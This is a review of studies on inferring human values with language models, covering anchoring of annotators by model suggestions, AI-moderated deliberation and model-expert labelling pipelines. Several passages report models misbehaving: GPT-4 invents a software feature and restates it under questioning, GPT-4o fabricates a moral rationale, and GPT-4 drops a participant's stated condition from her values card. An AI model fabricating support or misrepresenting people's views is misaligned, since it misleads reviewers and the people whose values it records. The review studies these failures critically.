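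One rejected concern shows how convincing an unfounded explanation can look. It was about a component that programs use to signal a login problem. The documentation calls it "the basic login exception" and doesn't mention personal data, but GPT-4's explanation cited a "manage user data" feature that exposes users' personal data. When the evaluator asked for clarification, GPT-4 repeated the invented feature and added that an app might share the data with third parties and damage the user's public image. The evaluator still rejected the concern, but someone who checked only the logic would have found little wrong, because each step is reasonable if the feature exists.

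### How many of the accepted concerns held up

Mougouei and colleagues noticed that evaluators had accepted long chains of reasoning from GPT-4 that were hard to trace back to the documentation, so they added two stages. GPT-4 reassessed the 364 accepted concerns, this time with Schwartz's definitions and 21 reference examples, and confirmed 309. Two people then rated each of these as valid or invalid.

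| Stage | Who judged | Concerns remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | GPT-4 | about 442 |
| Interactive review | One of seven evaluators | 364 |
| Reassessment | GPT-4 | 309 |
| Final rating | Two raters per concern | 229 |

The raters validated 74 per cent of the concerns that reached them. About 52 per cent of GPT-4's original proposals passed every stage, compared with the 82 per cent that evaluators had accepted. Some of the other 48 per cent may have been valid, because no person rated the 55 concerns that GPT-4 dropped when it reassessed them.

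These raters were less independent than the final figures suggest. For each concern, one rater was one of four people drawn from the original seven evaluators, but never the person who had accepted that concern. The other was one of two co-authors who had not taken part in the interactive review. Mougouei and colleagues calculated their reported kappa of 0.86 after a mediator had helped the raters settle their disagreements, so it partly measures how well the discussion went. For two smaller experiments in the same study, they calculated kappa before discussion and got 0.71 and 0.80.

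A valid rating also did not always mean that GPT-4 had named the right value. Some explanations described a real weakness in software security but linked it to the user's health or the security of her family. The raters counted these as valid and relabelled them "software security", which is not one of Schwartz's values. This makes sense for a programmer who wants to fix the weakness, but it is generous as a test of value inference because GPT-4 attached the wrong value to the problem.

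To get reference labels that were not influenced by GPT-4's arguments, Mougouei and colleagues had two raters read the documentation of 42 interfaces without seeing the model's explanations. Checking ten values for every interface would have required 840 judgements from the pair. The researchers instead gave them a list of values that might be at stake for each interface, drawn from GPT-4's earlier findings, and let them add others. The raters agreed on 21 concerns. Against these, GPT-4 had a precision of 68 per cent and a recall of 52 per cent.

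The list left out GPT-4's arguments but kept its suggestions, so it could still anchor the raters. It also directed their attention to what GPT-4 had already noticed. If the raters missed some of the concerns that GPT-4 missed, GPT-4's true recall is lower than 52 per cent.

Even at 52 per cent, GPT-4 missed about 10 of the 21 concerns, and evaluators who reviewed only its proposals could not have recovered them.

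### Persuasion or harder cases

The final raters validated 78 per cent of the concerns that evaluators had accepted immediately, but only 68 per cent of those accepted after clarification and the same share of those accepted after debate. Mougouei and colleagues suggest that follow-up discussion made evaluators more susceptible to persuasion.

The evaluators may also have questioned the concerns that were harder to judge. Nakamura and colleagues found that even experts agreed much less on texts that divided the models. Here, too, tradition and benevolence were difficult throughout. Evaluators agreed with GPT-4 less often about these values, and the final raters validated the smallest shares of concerns about them.

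If the concerns that evaluators questioned were weaker from the start than those they accepted at once, discussion may have helped. Suppose evaluators question 100 concerns, of which 55 are valid, and after discussion accept 75, of which 51 are valid. Their precision is 68 per cent, which is lower than the 78 per cent for concerns accepted at once but higher than the 55 per cent they would have had if they had accepted all 100.

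The gap might also be partly chance. Going by the published percentages, evaluators had accepted about 190 of the 309 concerns immediately and about 120 after discussion. With groups of that size, a difference of ten points or more would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

The study lacks a comparison that could separate persuasion from difficulty. When an evaluator doubted a concern, the researchers could have randomly assigned the evaluator either to receive GPT-4's clarification or to reread the documentation before deciding. If evaluators accepted more invalid concerns after receiving clarifications than after rereading, persuasion would be the likely cause.

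### How suggestions changed crowd workers' labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested anchoring with a comparison group of this kind, although on themes instead of values. In the experiment, 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance.

The workers labelled 200 quotations from group conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination held in New York in 2022. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes. Some are reasons for getting vaccinated, such as not wanting to catch the virus or basing decisions on data, and these are fairly close to values. Others, such as unmet community needs, are not.

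Five workers labelled each quotation in each condition. The control group saw only the quotation. The other three groups also saw GPT-4's labels, which they were free to reject. The second group saw them under the heading "Suggested tags", the third saw them under "Suggested tags from AI", and the fourth saw them already highlighted in the interface.

| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
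|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by at least three of five workers | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by at least four of five workers | 24% | 56 to 65% |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by all five workers | 8% | 28 to 38% |

The suggestions didn't save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected them to. Workers with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, which may explain some of the extra seconds they took. These workers felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the community better, but they did not do significantly better or worse on the questions that tested their understanding of the task.

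A majority of workers chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and at least twice that share when they did. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. All five workers agreed most often when the interface had already highlighted the labels.

The suggestions would also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Without them, basing decisions on data was the least common personal motive for vaccination, appearing 4 times in 200 quotations. When workers saw GPT-4's tags as text, it appeared 19 times, tying with getting back to normal as the second most common motive.

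Researchers often score models against labels like these, so Schroeder and colleagues calculated how accurate GPT-4 would appear. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations. When they repeated this with another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

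The rise was largest for themes that GPT-4 seems to have understood differently from the workers. Its F1 went from 0.20 to 0.76 for the role of community organisations in health education and support. The score stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic, where GPT-4 already matched the unassisted workers well.

This does not prove that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 themes to remember, a worker may forget one that fits, and a suggestion can remind her of it. Agreement among workers without suggestions was low to medium in a preliminary test, so their majority votes probably missed some themes too. But even if the assisted labels were better, they could not be used to measure GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4 helped produce them.

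Crowd workers may also be easier to influence than people who know the subject. Schroeder and colleagues call for tests with experts, who might reject suggestions more confidently. They cite a 2024 study by Alexander Choi and colleagues, which found that analysts listed different topics when they had seen a model's list first. Both models in the crowd experiment are now old. A more accurate model would give reviewers fewer errors to accept, but its suggestions might look more trustworthy.

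In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025), GPT-4o assigned moral foundations to 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and identified who was helping or harming whom. Nine annotators, most of them graduate students or academic researchers, read its labels and explanations and either confirmed or corrected them. The majority judged GPT-4o right about both the foundation and the roles in 90.8 per cent of cases, compared with 64.8 per cent in a version without explanations.

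Islam and Goldwasser conclude that the model's help makes annotation more accurate. But they measured accuracy by whether annotators accepted GPT-4o's labels, so the explanations may have made annotators more accurate or only more willing to agree. They also do not make clear whether annotators judged the same labels with and without explanations. If GPT-4o produced new labels when it did not have to explain them, those labels may have been worse.

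All nine annotators found the explanations helpful, and nearly all rated the task as easy with them. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since the crowd workers also felt more confident but did no better on the test questions.

Islam and Goldwasser give an example of a misleading explanation. One tweet reported only that the Pentagon would require COVID-19 vaccination for all troops by 15 September. GPT-4o labelled it with the authority foundation and generated the explanation that the Pentagon was using its authority to protect the troops' health. The tweet contained no moral judgement and no mention of the troops' health.

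### Confirming a label and choosing one

People who review a model's label decide whether it is acceptable, while people who choose their own decide which label fits best.

For *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) wrote moral dilemmas with the help of GPT-4o and had three other models assign a value to each possible action. They usually kept the label that at least two models chose. They then asked twelve graduate students to confirm the labels for 120 dilemmas, with three students checking each dilemma. The students agreed with 80.3 per cent of the labels based on moral foundations and 83.5 per cent of those based on Schwartz's values.

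The students were instructed to judge whether the label was the most appropriate of the available values, but they could answer only that the behaviour did or did not align with the value. In one dilemma, a person gives a sandwich to a hungry stranger, and the models' label is benevolence. A student could easily say that this aligns with benevolence. But the definition on the students' own list limits benevolence to the welfare of people one is close to, so universalism is the better choice. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models often mistake universalism for benevolence. A student who has to choose from all ten values has more reason to notice this mistake than one who only has to say yes or no.

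In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) showed models pictures of the same person in different religious, national and economic settings, and asked what that person valued. They then used GPT-5.4 to sort the answers into moral foundations. They describe its agreement with human annotators as moderate to substantial, terms researchers usually apply to kappas between about 0.4 and 0.8.

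Agreement above 80 per cent does not show that Wu's models were more accurate than GPT-5.4. A percentage includes agreement by chance, which kappa removes. Answering yes or no at random will confirm half of all labels, while picking one of ten values at random will match a tenth of them. The materials also differ, and dilemmas written around a conflict of values may be easier to label than a model's remarks about a stranger in a picture.

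Asking reviewers to confirm a model's labels can produce higher agreement than asking annotators to choose their own, even when nobody is anchored by the model's answer. Suppose 100 residents comment on solar panels. Sixty comments clearly express one value, and 40 could express either thrift or sustainability. A model labels the 60 clear comments correctly and picks one of the two plausible values for each of the others. Reviewers who accept any plausible label will confirm all 100. Annotators who choose a value themselves, picking at random when two are plausible, will match the model on the 60 clear comments and about 20 of the others, for about 80 per cent agreement.

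The same difference affects agreement between people. Islam and Goldwasser report an alpha of 0.979 among their annotators, far above the 0.61 that Nakamura's students reached on their easier questions. But Islam and Goldwasser's annotators all started with the same proposed label and decided whether to change it. If most of them accepted most labels, they would agree with each other almost automatically.

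### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have people judge before they see the model's answer. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts from a university counselling programme coded 60 emotional-support responses without seeing the models' labels. The best evidence for this safeguard is the difference between the crowd workers who saw suggestions and those who did not. In that experiment, judging first would not have taken extra time, since workers without suggestions were faster.

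A reviewer could also record her own label before seeing the model's. The record would show any change she then made, and someone could ask her why. The model's label could still alert her to something she missed, which is the main benefit of a suggestion. None of the experiments described here tested this order, so we don't know how often people would change a correct answer.

Separate raters provide some protection. In the study of software interfaces, the final raters did not validate 80 of the 309 concerns that an evaluator had accepted and GPT-4 had confirmed. Many of these would otherwise have gone into the results.

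Four of the six raters, however, had already seen GPT-4's reasoning as evaluators, and all six judged the concerns as GPT-4 had worded them. A new rater has no earlier decision to defend, but a misleading argument can persuade her too.

Source checks require the reviewer to find the passage that supports each claim. This works well against invented facts, such as the login component's "manage user data" feature. But telling reviewers to trace claims to the source is not enough. The evaluators had the documentation and knew that every explanation had to be traceable to it, yet they still accepted concerns that later raters did not validate.

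Source checks are also less useful when the facts are right and the inference is wrong. GPT-4 judged that a component that sends requests over the internet violated the value of protecting the environment because it had no environmental feature. The documentation doesn't mention such a feature, but that is no evidence of harm. Similarly, a reviewer can confirm that the resident wrote about payback time, but the comment won't show whether she would still want the panels if they never paid for themselves.

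People's and models' judgements may also differ on whether a source supports a claim. Mougouei and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5, rate the 229 validated concerns on five-point scales for factuality, plausibility and specificity. The models' ratings differed most on factuality. Four of the six models gave average scores just above 3 across the three criteria. On the factuality scale, a 3 means that linking the concern to the documentation takes some interpretation.

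Only modest evidence supports having the model check its own work. In a test on 33 interfaces, adding definitions and reference examples to GPT-4's instructions raised its precision from 62 to 70 per cent and its recall from 50 to 53 per cent. With so few interfaces, these differences could easily be chance. Schroeder and colleagues propose showing reviewers how confident the model is, or several possible labels instead of one. A reviewer who sees both thrift and sustainability next to the resident's comment at least knows there is a choice to make. However, Schroeder and colleagues have not tested whether this reduces anchoring.

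Comparing labels with a separate measurement can reveal problems that reviewers of individual labels would miss. Howard and colleagues wanted to measure moral foundations with the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Three models from 2026 independently sorted its questions, and the researchers kept the 88 on which at least two models chose the same foundation. The models agreed well with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.70) and substantially with human annotators.

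Howard and colleagues then compared the resulting country scores with those from a questionnaire designed to measure moral foundations, using the 15 countries that both covered. For authority, sanctity and loyalty, the two rankings were very similar, with correlations of at least 0.84. For care, the correlation was −0.48, so countries that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other. The models may have sorted the questions badly, or the survey may contain too few good questions about care. Howard and colleagues left care out of their comparisons with the surveys.

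## What moderators add when values are drawn from group discussion

A moderator can influence what a resident says, whereas someone who reviews a model's labels works with words she has already written. If a moderator at a town meeting asks why the panels' eight-year payback matters to her, she might say that she worries about living on a pension, or that panels that pay for themselves will spread faster and do more for the climate. An analyst would learn more from either answer than from her original comment. But the question steers her towards money, and a moderator who asked about her grandchildren might have heard a different answer.

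### How moderators change the evidence

Asking people for their reasons helps because many comments could reflect any of several values. But people who have no reason ready may feel obliged to give one, and they will probably choose one that sounds respectable.

Moderators make the evidence more complete by drawing in quiet participants. If only homeowners talk, an analyst will hear a lot about payback times and very little about rented flats. But a tenant may simply agree with the last speaker when the moderator calls on her in front of her neighbours, and the analyst then counts one person's value twice.

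Moderators also decide when two statements express the same value, as the Axies groups did when they merged their lists. Without merging, a value can look less common than it is because people word it differently. Too much merging hides disagreement. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four friends who agree to consider safety when they choose how to travel. One friend rates a private car 7 for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, and another rates it 1. A third rates it 3 because he thinks he drives badly. Recording only that all four care about safety would be accurate but would not help them much in planning the trip.

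Finally, a moderator can summarise the discussion and ask the group whether the summary is right. Participants can correct a misreading immediately. But the summary can anchor their views, and someone who only half agrees may let it pass to avoid holding up the meeting.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested automated versions of some of these acts. In the larger of two experiments, 225 groups of three each held three five-minute text discussions about how to divide a real donation budget among charities. In random order, each group had one discussion without a moderator, one with a language model that summarised, and one with a model that looked for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and tried to correct them, often by asking questions. After each discussion, every participant privately proposed a division.

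| Moderator | Messages from participants | Variance in messages among group members | Share given to the Global Fund for Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 2.22 | baseline |
| Summarising model | 14.0 | 2.39 | 3.8 points lower |
| Problem-spotting model | 14.0 | 2.14 | 5.5 points lower |

Neither model significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without one. Participants still preferred the moderated discussions, and many said the moderator had made the discussions more inclusive. But the number of messages varied about as much between members as before, so quieter members did not gain a larger share of the conversation.

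Both models also changed what people chose. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the models made unusual divisions seem more legitimate by repeating participants' proposals. This analysis was exploratory, but the shifts are unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons across nine charities and two models. An analyst who inferred people's priorities from these donations would have reached slightly different conclusions depending on the moderator.

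### Whether discussion reveals values or forms them

A moderator can uncover a value only if the resident already has it. Liscio and colleagues recommend discussion as a way to become aware of one's priorities, but they also note that values can be emergent, so some may not exist until a situation requires them. A resident who has never thought about wind turbines may not rank landscape against sustainability until a neighbour describes the view from his kitchen. If she forms a ranking during that conversation, an analyst who records it is measuring something the discussion helped create.

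In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) see such changes as a kind of learning. Drawing on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, they call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. For example, a parent who insists on discipline may realise that she wanted her son to achieve something, and that curiosity would serve this aim better. On this view, the change counts as clarification if she endorses it afterwards.

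However, people also endorse values they have been persuaded to adopt. If a skilful moderator talks a resident into caring about the view, the resident may be sincerely grateful that the moderator pointed it out.

A better test would be to randomly assign similar residents to moderators who lean in opposite directions. If both groups reach similar priorities, the discussions probably clarified what the residents already cared about. If each group adopts and endorses its moderator's priorities, the moderators probably supplied them. Researchers could also tell residents how the moderator had steered them, then ask about their priorities again some weeks later, away from the group. A value they still hold then is more likely to be their own, though people can also hold on to beliefs that someone talked them into.

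In a related experiment described in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflect on a policy in dialogue with an AI before a group discussion, some follow written instructions, and others do neither. Comparing the first two groups isolates what the AI's questions add to reflection. The measures include how certain participants are of their positions, but participants can become more certain because they were persuaded as well as because they clarified their own views.

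### Letting a model interview people about their values

Klingefjord and colleagues tested their approach with a sample of 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

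GPT-4 then interviewed the participant to find the values behind their slogans and rules. It could ask what good a rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It used the answers to write a *values card*, which has a title and lists what someone with that value pays attention to when choosing. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants.

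Before a participant saw the new card, the software looked for similar cards from earlier participants, and a language model judged whether any expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw that card instead and said how well it represented them. This merging left 85 values. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the merged card afterwards, and 95 per cent felt that it represented them well. The Axies experiments did not include a similar check with the people whose opinions the annotators read.

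To compare the values, GPT-4 wrote short stories about invented people who move from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They call the resulting network of 100 arrows a *moral graph*.

They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, which passes support along the arrows. Suppose one arrow leads from obedience to discipline and another from discipline to curiosity. Every value starts with 1 point and, in the algorithm's usual setting, passes on 85 per cent of its score. Obedience scores 1, discipline scores 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, and curiosity scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57. Simply counting incoming arrows would tie discipline and curiosity at one each.

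In the main results, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair. In an appendix, they describe this 89 per cent as people who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, since a person can think the position is fair and still prefer her own value.

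One published interview shows how a value card can omit a condition that the participant set. She began by calling abortion murder, and GPT-4 later drafted a card headed "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging people of other faiths would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card concerned only her own interactions with ChatGPT. When she objected again, it repeated this and asked whether the card was accurate on that understanding. Her final answer was yes, but only with fellow Christians. GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, and the published card doesn't include her condition. An analyst who saw only the card would think she supported religious observance in general, which she had refused to do.

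The stories are another weak point. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each one to make the change seem a plausible gain in wisdom. In the story about discipline, the parent learns that curiosity can be a stronger motive for growth. Someone could just as easily write about a parent who learns that a curious child without discipline never finishes anything. If participants approved of both stories, their judgements would reflect the storytelling more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

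They also present some evidence that the graph brings out expertise. Among the 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was informed autonomy. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. This is encouraging, but it is a result for one value on one question, and that value came up in only 22 per cent of the 60 interviews.

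### An AI mediator and human mediators

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for a group to endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would agree under ideal conditions of debate.

The participants, usually five to a group, never talk to each other. Each privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The software counts these predicted rankings as votes to choose which drafts to show. Participants then rank those drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions.

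To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105).

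The human mediators were not professionals, though, and they could not revise their statements after hearing criticism. They also could not talk to the participants, ask for reasons or bring someone into the conversation. The experiment therefore compares people and software at writing summaries, which is only part of what a moderator does.

The closest thing to a test of accuracy came from 155 outside raters, who found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although Tessler and colleagues list perceived fairness among the advantages in their summary.

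The study also measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group for and against a position. If four members are in favour and one is against, the gap is 80 − 20 = 60 points. After mediation, the gap widened by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In 75 other groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Agreement did not change in these groups, so reading other people's views was evidently not enough to produce the shift.

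This is good evidence that mediation can change the views it collects. It is less clear whether people clarified their views or were persuaded to change them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards the side that more of the machine's statements had favoured, and found no such relationship. This is evidence against a crude bias, but a balanced statement can still influence people through the reasons it includes.

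In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, separate groups discussed the same nine questions. On five of these, opinions tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. If each group had been swayed only by its own members, the groups should have moved in different directions. But they all had the same mediator, so the result can't rule out its influence.

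A statement that everyone endorses may also hide the values behind it. The resident who wants a smaller bill and a neighbour who wants to protect the climate can both accept that the town should help households buy solar panels. Their agreement is useful to a council that has to make a decision, but an analyst who wants to know their reasons would learn more from the paragraphs they wrote at the start.

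### Community moderators as informants

Researchers can also ask moderators what their community values. The moderators of an online forum probably read more posts than most members, and they know which rules cause arguments. But they see a lot of the worst behaviour, which may lead them to put order ahead of the things members come for. They may also have written the rules, and members who disliked those rules may have left.

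Members' votes provide a different kind of evidence. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) examines highly upvoted content in 80 Reddit communities. Every community rewarded humorous and concise content in the 2016 data, and every community except one for legal advice rewarded humour in 2022. A moderator asked about her community's values might well name accuracy or civility and not think of humour.

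Votes are also biased, since they don't capture the views of people who read without voting. A member may also upvote a joke and still wish the forum were more serious. To find out where moderators and members differ, a researcher would have to ask both groups to rank the same values for the same forum, and include members who rarely post.

### Scale and the choices of designers

Human moderators can lead only so many discussions. The municipality would have needed about 230 meetings to bring together the 1,376 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation in groups of six. Liscio and colleagues note that software can help human moderators improve a discussion, but that this still takes many moderators.

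The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could handle hundreds of participants at once, although they tested groups of no more than five. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with automation, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

Automation also changes who makes the interpretive choices. A human moderator makes many of them during the meeting, where participants can object, while the designers of an automated moderator make them in advance for every group that uses it. One such choice is the voting rule. The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, under which a statement that beats every other in head-to-head votes always wins. Suppose five residents rank three statements as follows.

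| Statement | Three residents | Two residents |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on solar panels | 1st | 3rd |
| Split the money between panels and insulation | 2nd | 2nd |
| Spend everything on insulation | 3rd | 1st |

The first statement beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins, although two residents like it least. A rule designed to avoid anyone's last choice would pick the second. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises the Schulze method for this reason and calls for a rule that guarantees minorities some influence.

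In practice the machine did better than this example suggests. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and Tessler and colleagues estimate that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But these averages over the groups they tested don't guarantee that the two residents' opinions would get that much weight in any particular election.

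The result also depends on the model that predicts people's rankings. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the Habermas Machine, warns that such a model may wrongly predict the rankings of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. A better voting rule can compensate for only some of these errors. When the prediction is wrong, the ranking counted as a resident's own does not reflect her opinion, although she can still rank the drafts she sees and criticise the winner.

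Designers also decide what a discussion is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues had already considered whether agreement is a desirable aim, and argued that a group statement can record a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This is a reasonable defence, but the machine still selects statements by how highly participants are likely to rank them, so it will pass over an accurate account that nobody likes.

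Designers can leave some of these choices to another model. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own rules for moderating, based on discussions among 144 groups of three. A second model judged whether each new version improved on the last, and its judgements agreed fairly well with human annotators' (Cohen's kappa of 0.70). Liu and colleagues then used the finished rules in 462 discussions among new groups. The moderator spoke about 25 per cent less often than earlier ones with hand-written instructions, and participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking.

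The two sets of discussions came from separate studies without random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement. The researchers measured participants' experience, their opinion of the moderator and outcomes such as whether the group agreed. These measures don't show whether the moderator helped anyone understand what the participants valued. A model that learns to avoid friction might also learn not to ask the awkward question that would reveal why a resident wants solar panels. However, the model's 53 rules are in plain language, so a town could read them before using it to moderate a meeting.

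## Dividing the work between models and experts

After a consultation, a town may have 10,000 comments and one expert to label them. At a minute per comment, she would need about 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A language model could finish much sooner but would make mistakes. The town has to decide which comments the expert should read and what it can claim about the rest.

### Reading fewer comments

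The researchers who analysed the Dutch COVID-19 consultation by hand had one month to design the survey, collect the answers and advise the government. Six experts read comments from 2,237 of the 26,293 participants. *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether crowd workers guided by software could match the experts with less reading. The method, HyEnA, extends a 2022 version and produces a list of key arguments. These arguments, like the statements that Friedman and colleagues extracted, are more specific than values. For example, one parent wrote that her daughter missed her friends, and a worker turned this into the argument that meeting up is good for children's psychological health.

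The study covered three policies: letting young people meet in small groups, lifting restrictions for people who were immune, and reopening restaurants and entertainment venues. For each policy, five crowd workers each read 51 opinions and wrote down every new argument they found. As in Axies, the software looked for opinions unlike those a worker had already seen. It picked out the five most different, and a second program chose the clearest of them.

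Other workers then compared the arguments two at a time and said whether they were similar. The software reduced the number of comparisons they had to make by about 60 per cent. It ranked the pairs from most to least similar by its own estimate and showed workers a pair from the middle. If they called that pair similar, the software counted every pair above it as similar, and if they didn't, it counted every pair below it as different. It then grouped the similar arguments, and ChatGPT wrote one key argument for each group.

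| | Automated method | HyEnA | Six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions read | 36,781, by software | 765, by people | about 3,100, by people (estimate) |
| Coverage | 0.16 | 0.34 | not measured |
| Precision | 0.56 | 0.80 | not measured |

Coverage is the share of opinions that a method links to a key argument, and precision is the share of those links that most crowd workers judged correct. HyEnA led in coverage partly because the comparison used the 765 opinions from which HyEnA's workers had written their arguments. When van der Meer and colleagues counted all the opinions each method had processed, HyEnA was slightly ahead on two policies and behind on the third. The automated method also dates from 2020, so the comparison is little evidence of how HyEnA would do against a current language model.

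HyEnA found 25 of the experts' 30 arguments, missing one about herd immunity, for example. It also found 10 that the experts didn't have, including one about young people's physical health. Its workers read about a quarter as many opinions as the experts did, but they also compared 3,302 pairs of arguments, with at least three people judging each pair. Van der Meer and colleagues call these comparisons, about 10,000 judgements in all, the most labour-intensive part of the method. They don't report how many hours either group worked. The study therefore shows a large saving in expert time, since HyEnA needed experts only to tidy a list of topics, but it doesn't show a saving in human time overall.

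The comparison between HyEnA and the expert analysis does not show how much the software's choice of opinions contributed, because the two methods also differed in who read the opinions and how they merged the results.

### Sending people the cases that divide the models

A town that wants a label for every comment can use *routing*, where a model labels the easy comments and people label the rest. The simplest rule, taken from uncertainty sampling, is to send people the comments where the model's confidence is lowest. If the town uses several models, it can send people the comments that the models label differently.

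In *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to label 2,865 news articles with 54 values. Each label records which person or institution in the article a value concerns, and whether their conduct agrees with or contradicts that value. In one article, a father fails to protect his daughter from her mother's alcoholism, so he is labeled as contradicting the value of being responsible.

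Three models first proposed labels independently. If all three proposed the same value in the same direction, the label stayed. A second group of three models then checked each remaining proposal against the article and answered yes or no. The label stayed if all three answered yes and was removed if all three answered no. If they disagreed, the label went to student annotators and stayed only if they accepted it unanimously.

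| Who settled the label | Labels kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Reasoner, by proposing it independently | 77,913 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, by confirming it | 75,048 | 44.7% |
| Students | 15,100 | 9.0% |

The 32 students spent 455 hours on this work, or 1.8 minutes for each label they kept, including time spent on proposals they rejected. At that pace, all 168,061 labels would have taken them about 5,000 hours. Some students volunteered, and the others received about $2,500 in total. The models cost about $3,200, which also covered dividing the articles into events. Experts would have cost more than students, so routing would have saved more money.

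Five other annotators, also students, then checked a sample of 285 items from the finished dataset. They judged the value label correct in 83 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring. If the sample is representative, about 26,000 of the labels are wrong or doubtful. People settled only 15,100 labels, so even if all of those were wrong, the models would still have settled more than 10,000 wrong or doubtful labels without human help.

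Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for each route, so the paper doesn't show whether agreement between models is a good reason to skip human review. Their check also covered only labels in the dataset. If all three models in the first group missed a value, no student had the chance to add it.

### When models agree and are wrong

Suppose three models each mislabel 20 per cent of comments. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together on only 0.8 per cent, so their agreement is good evidence that a label is correct. If they all make the same mistakes, they will always agree, 20 per cent of their labels will still be wrong, and an expert who is sent only the comments they disagree on will receive none.

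Real models are somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models on the same test questions and found that two models often gave the same wrong answer. When both models were accurate, they shared a larger proportion of their mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. But a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not always select its answer.

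Unlike a legal question, a comment about solar panels may have no official answer. Still, Chetvergov and colleagues found that models share at least one habit when labelling values, which is to label universalism as benevolence. Wang and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell back on the idea of a good parent when it labelled a father as someone who acts responsibly. If three larger models relied on the same idea to label another father, the label would enter the dataset without human review. The second group of models is only a partial safeguard, because both groups include models from OpenAI and Google.

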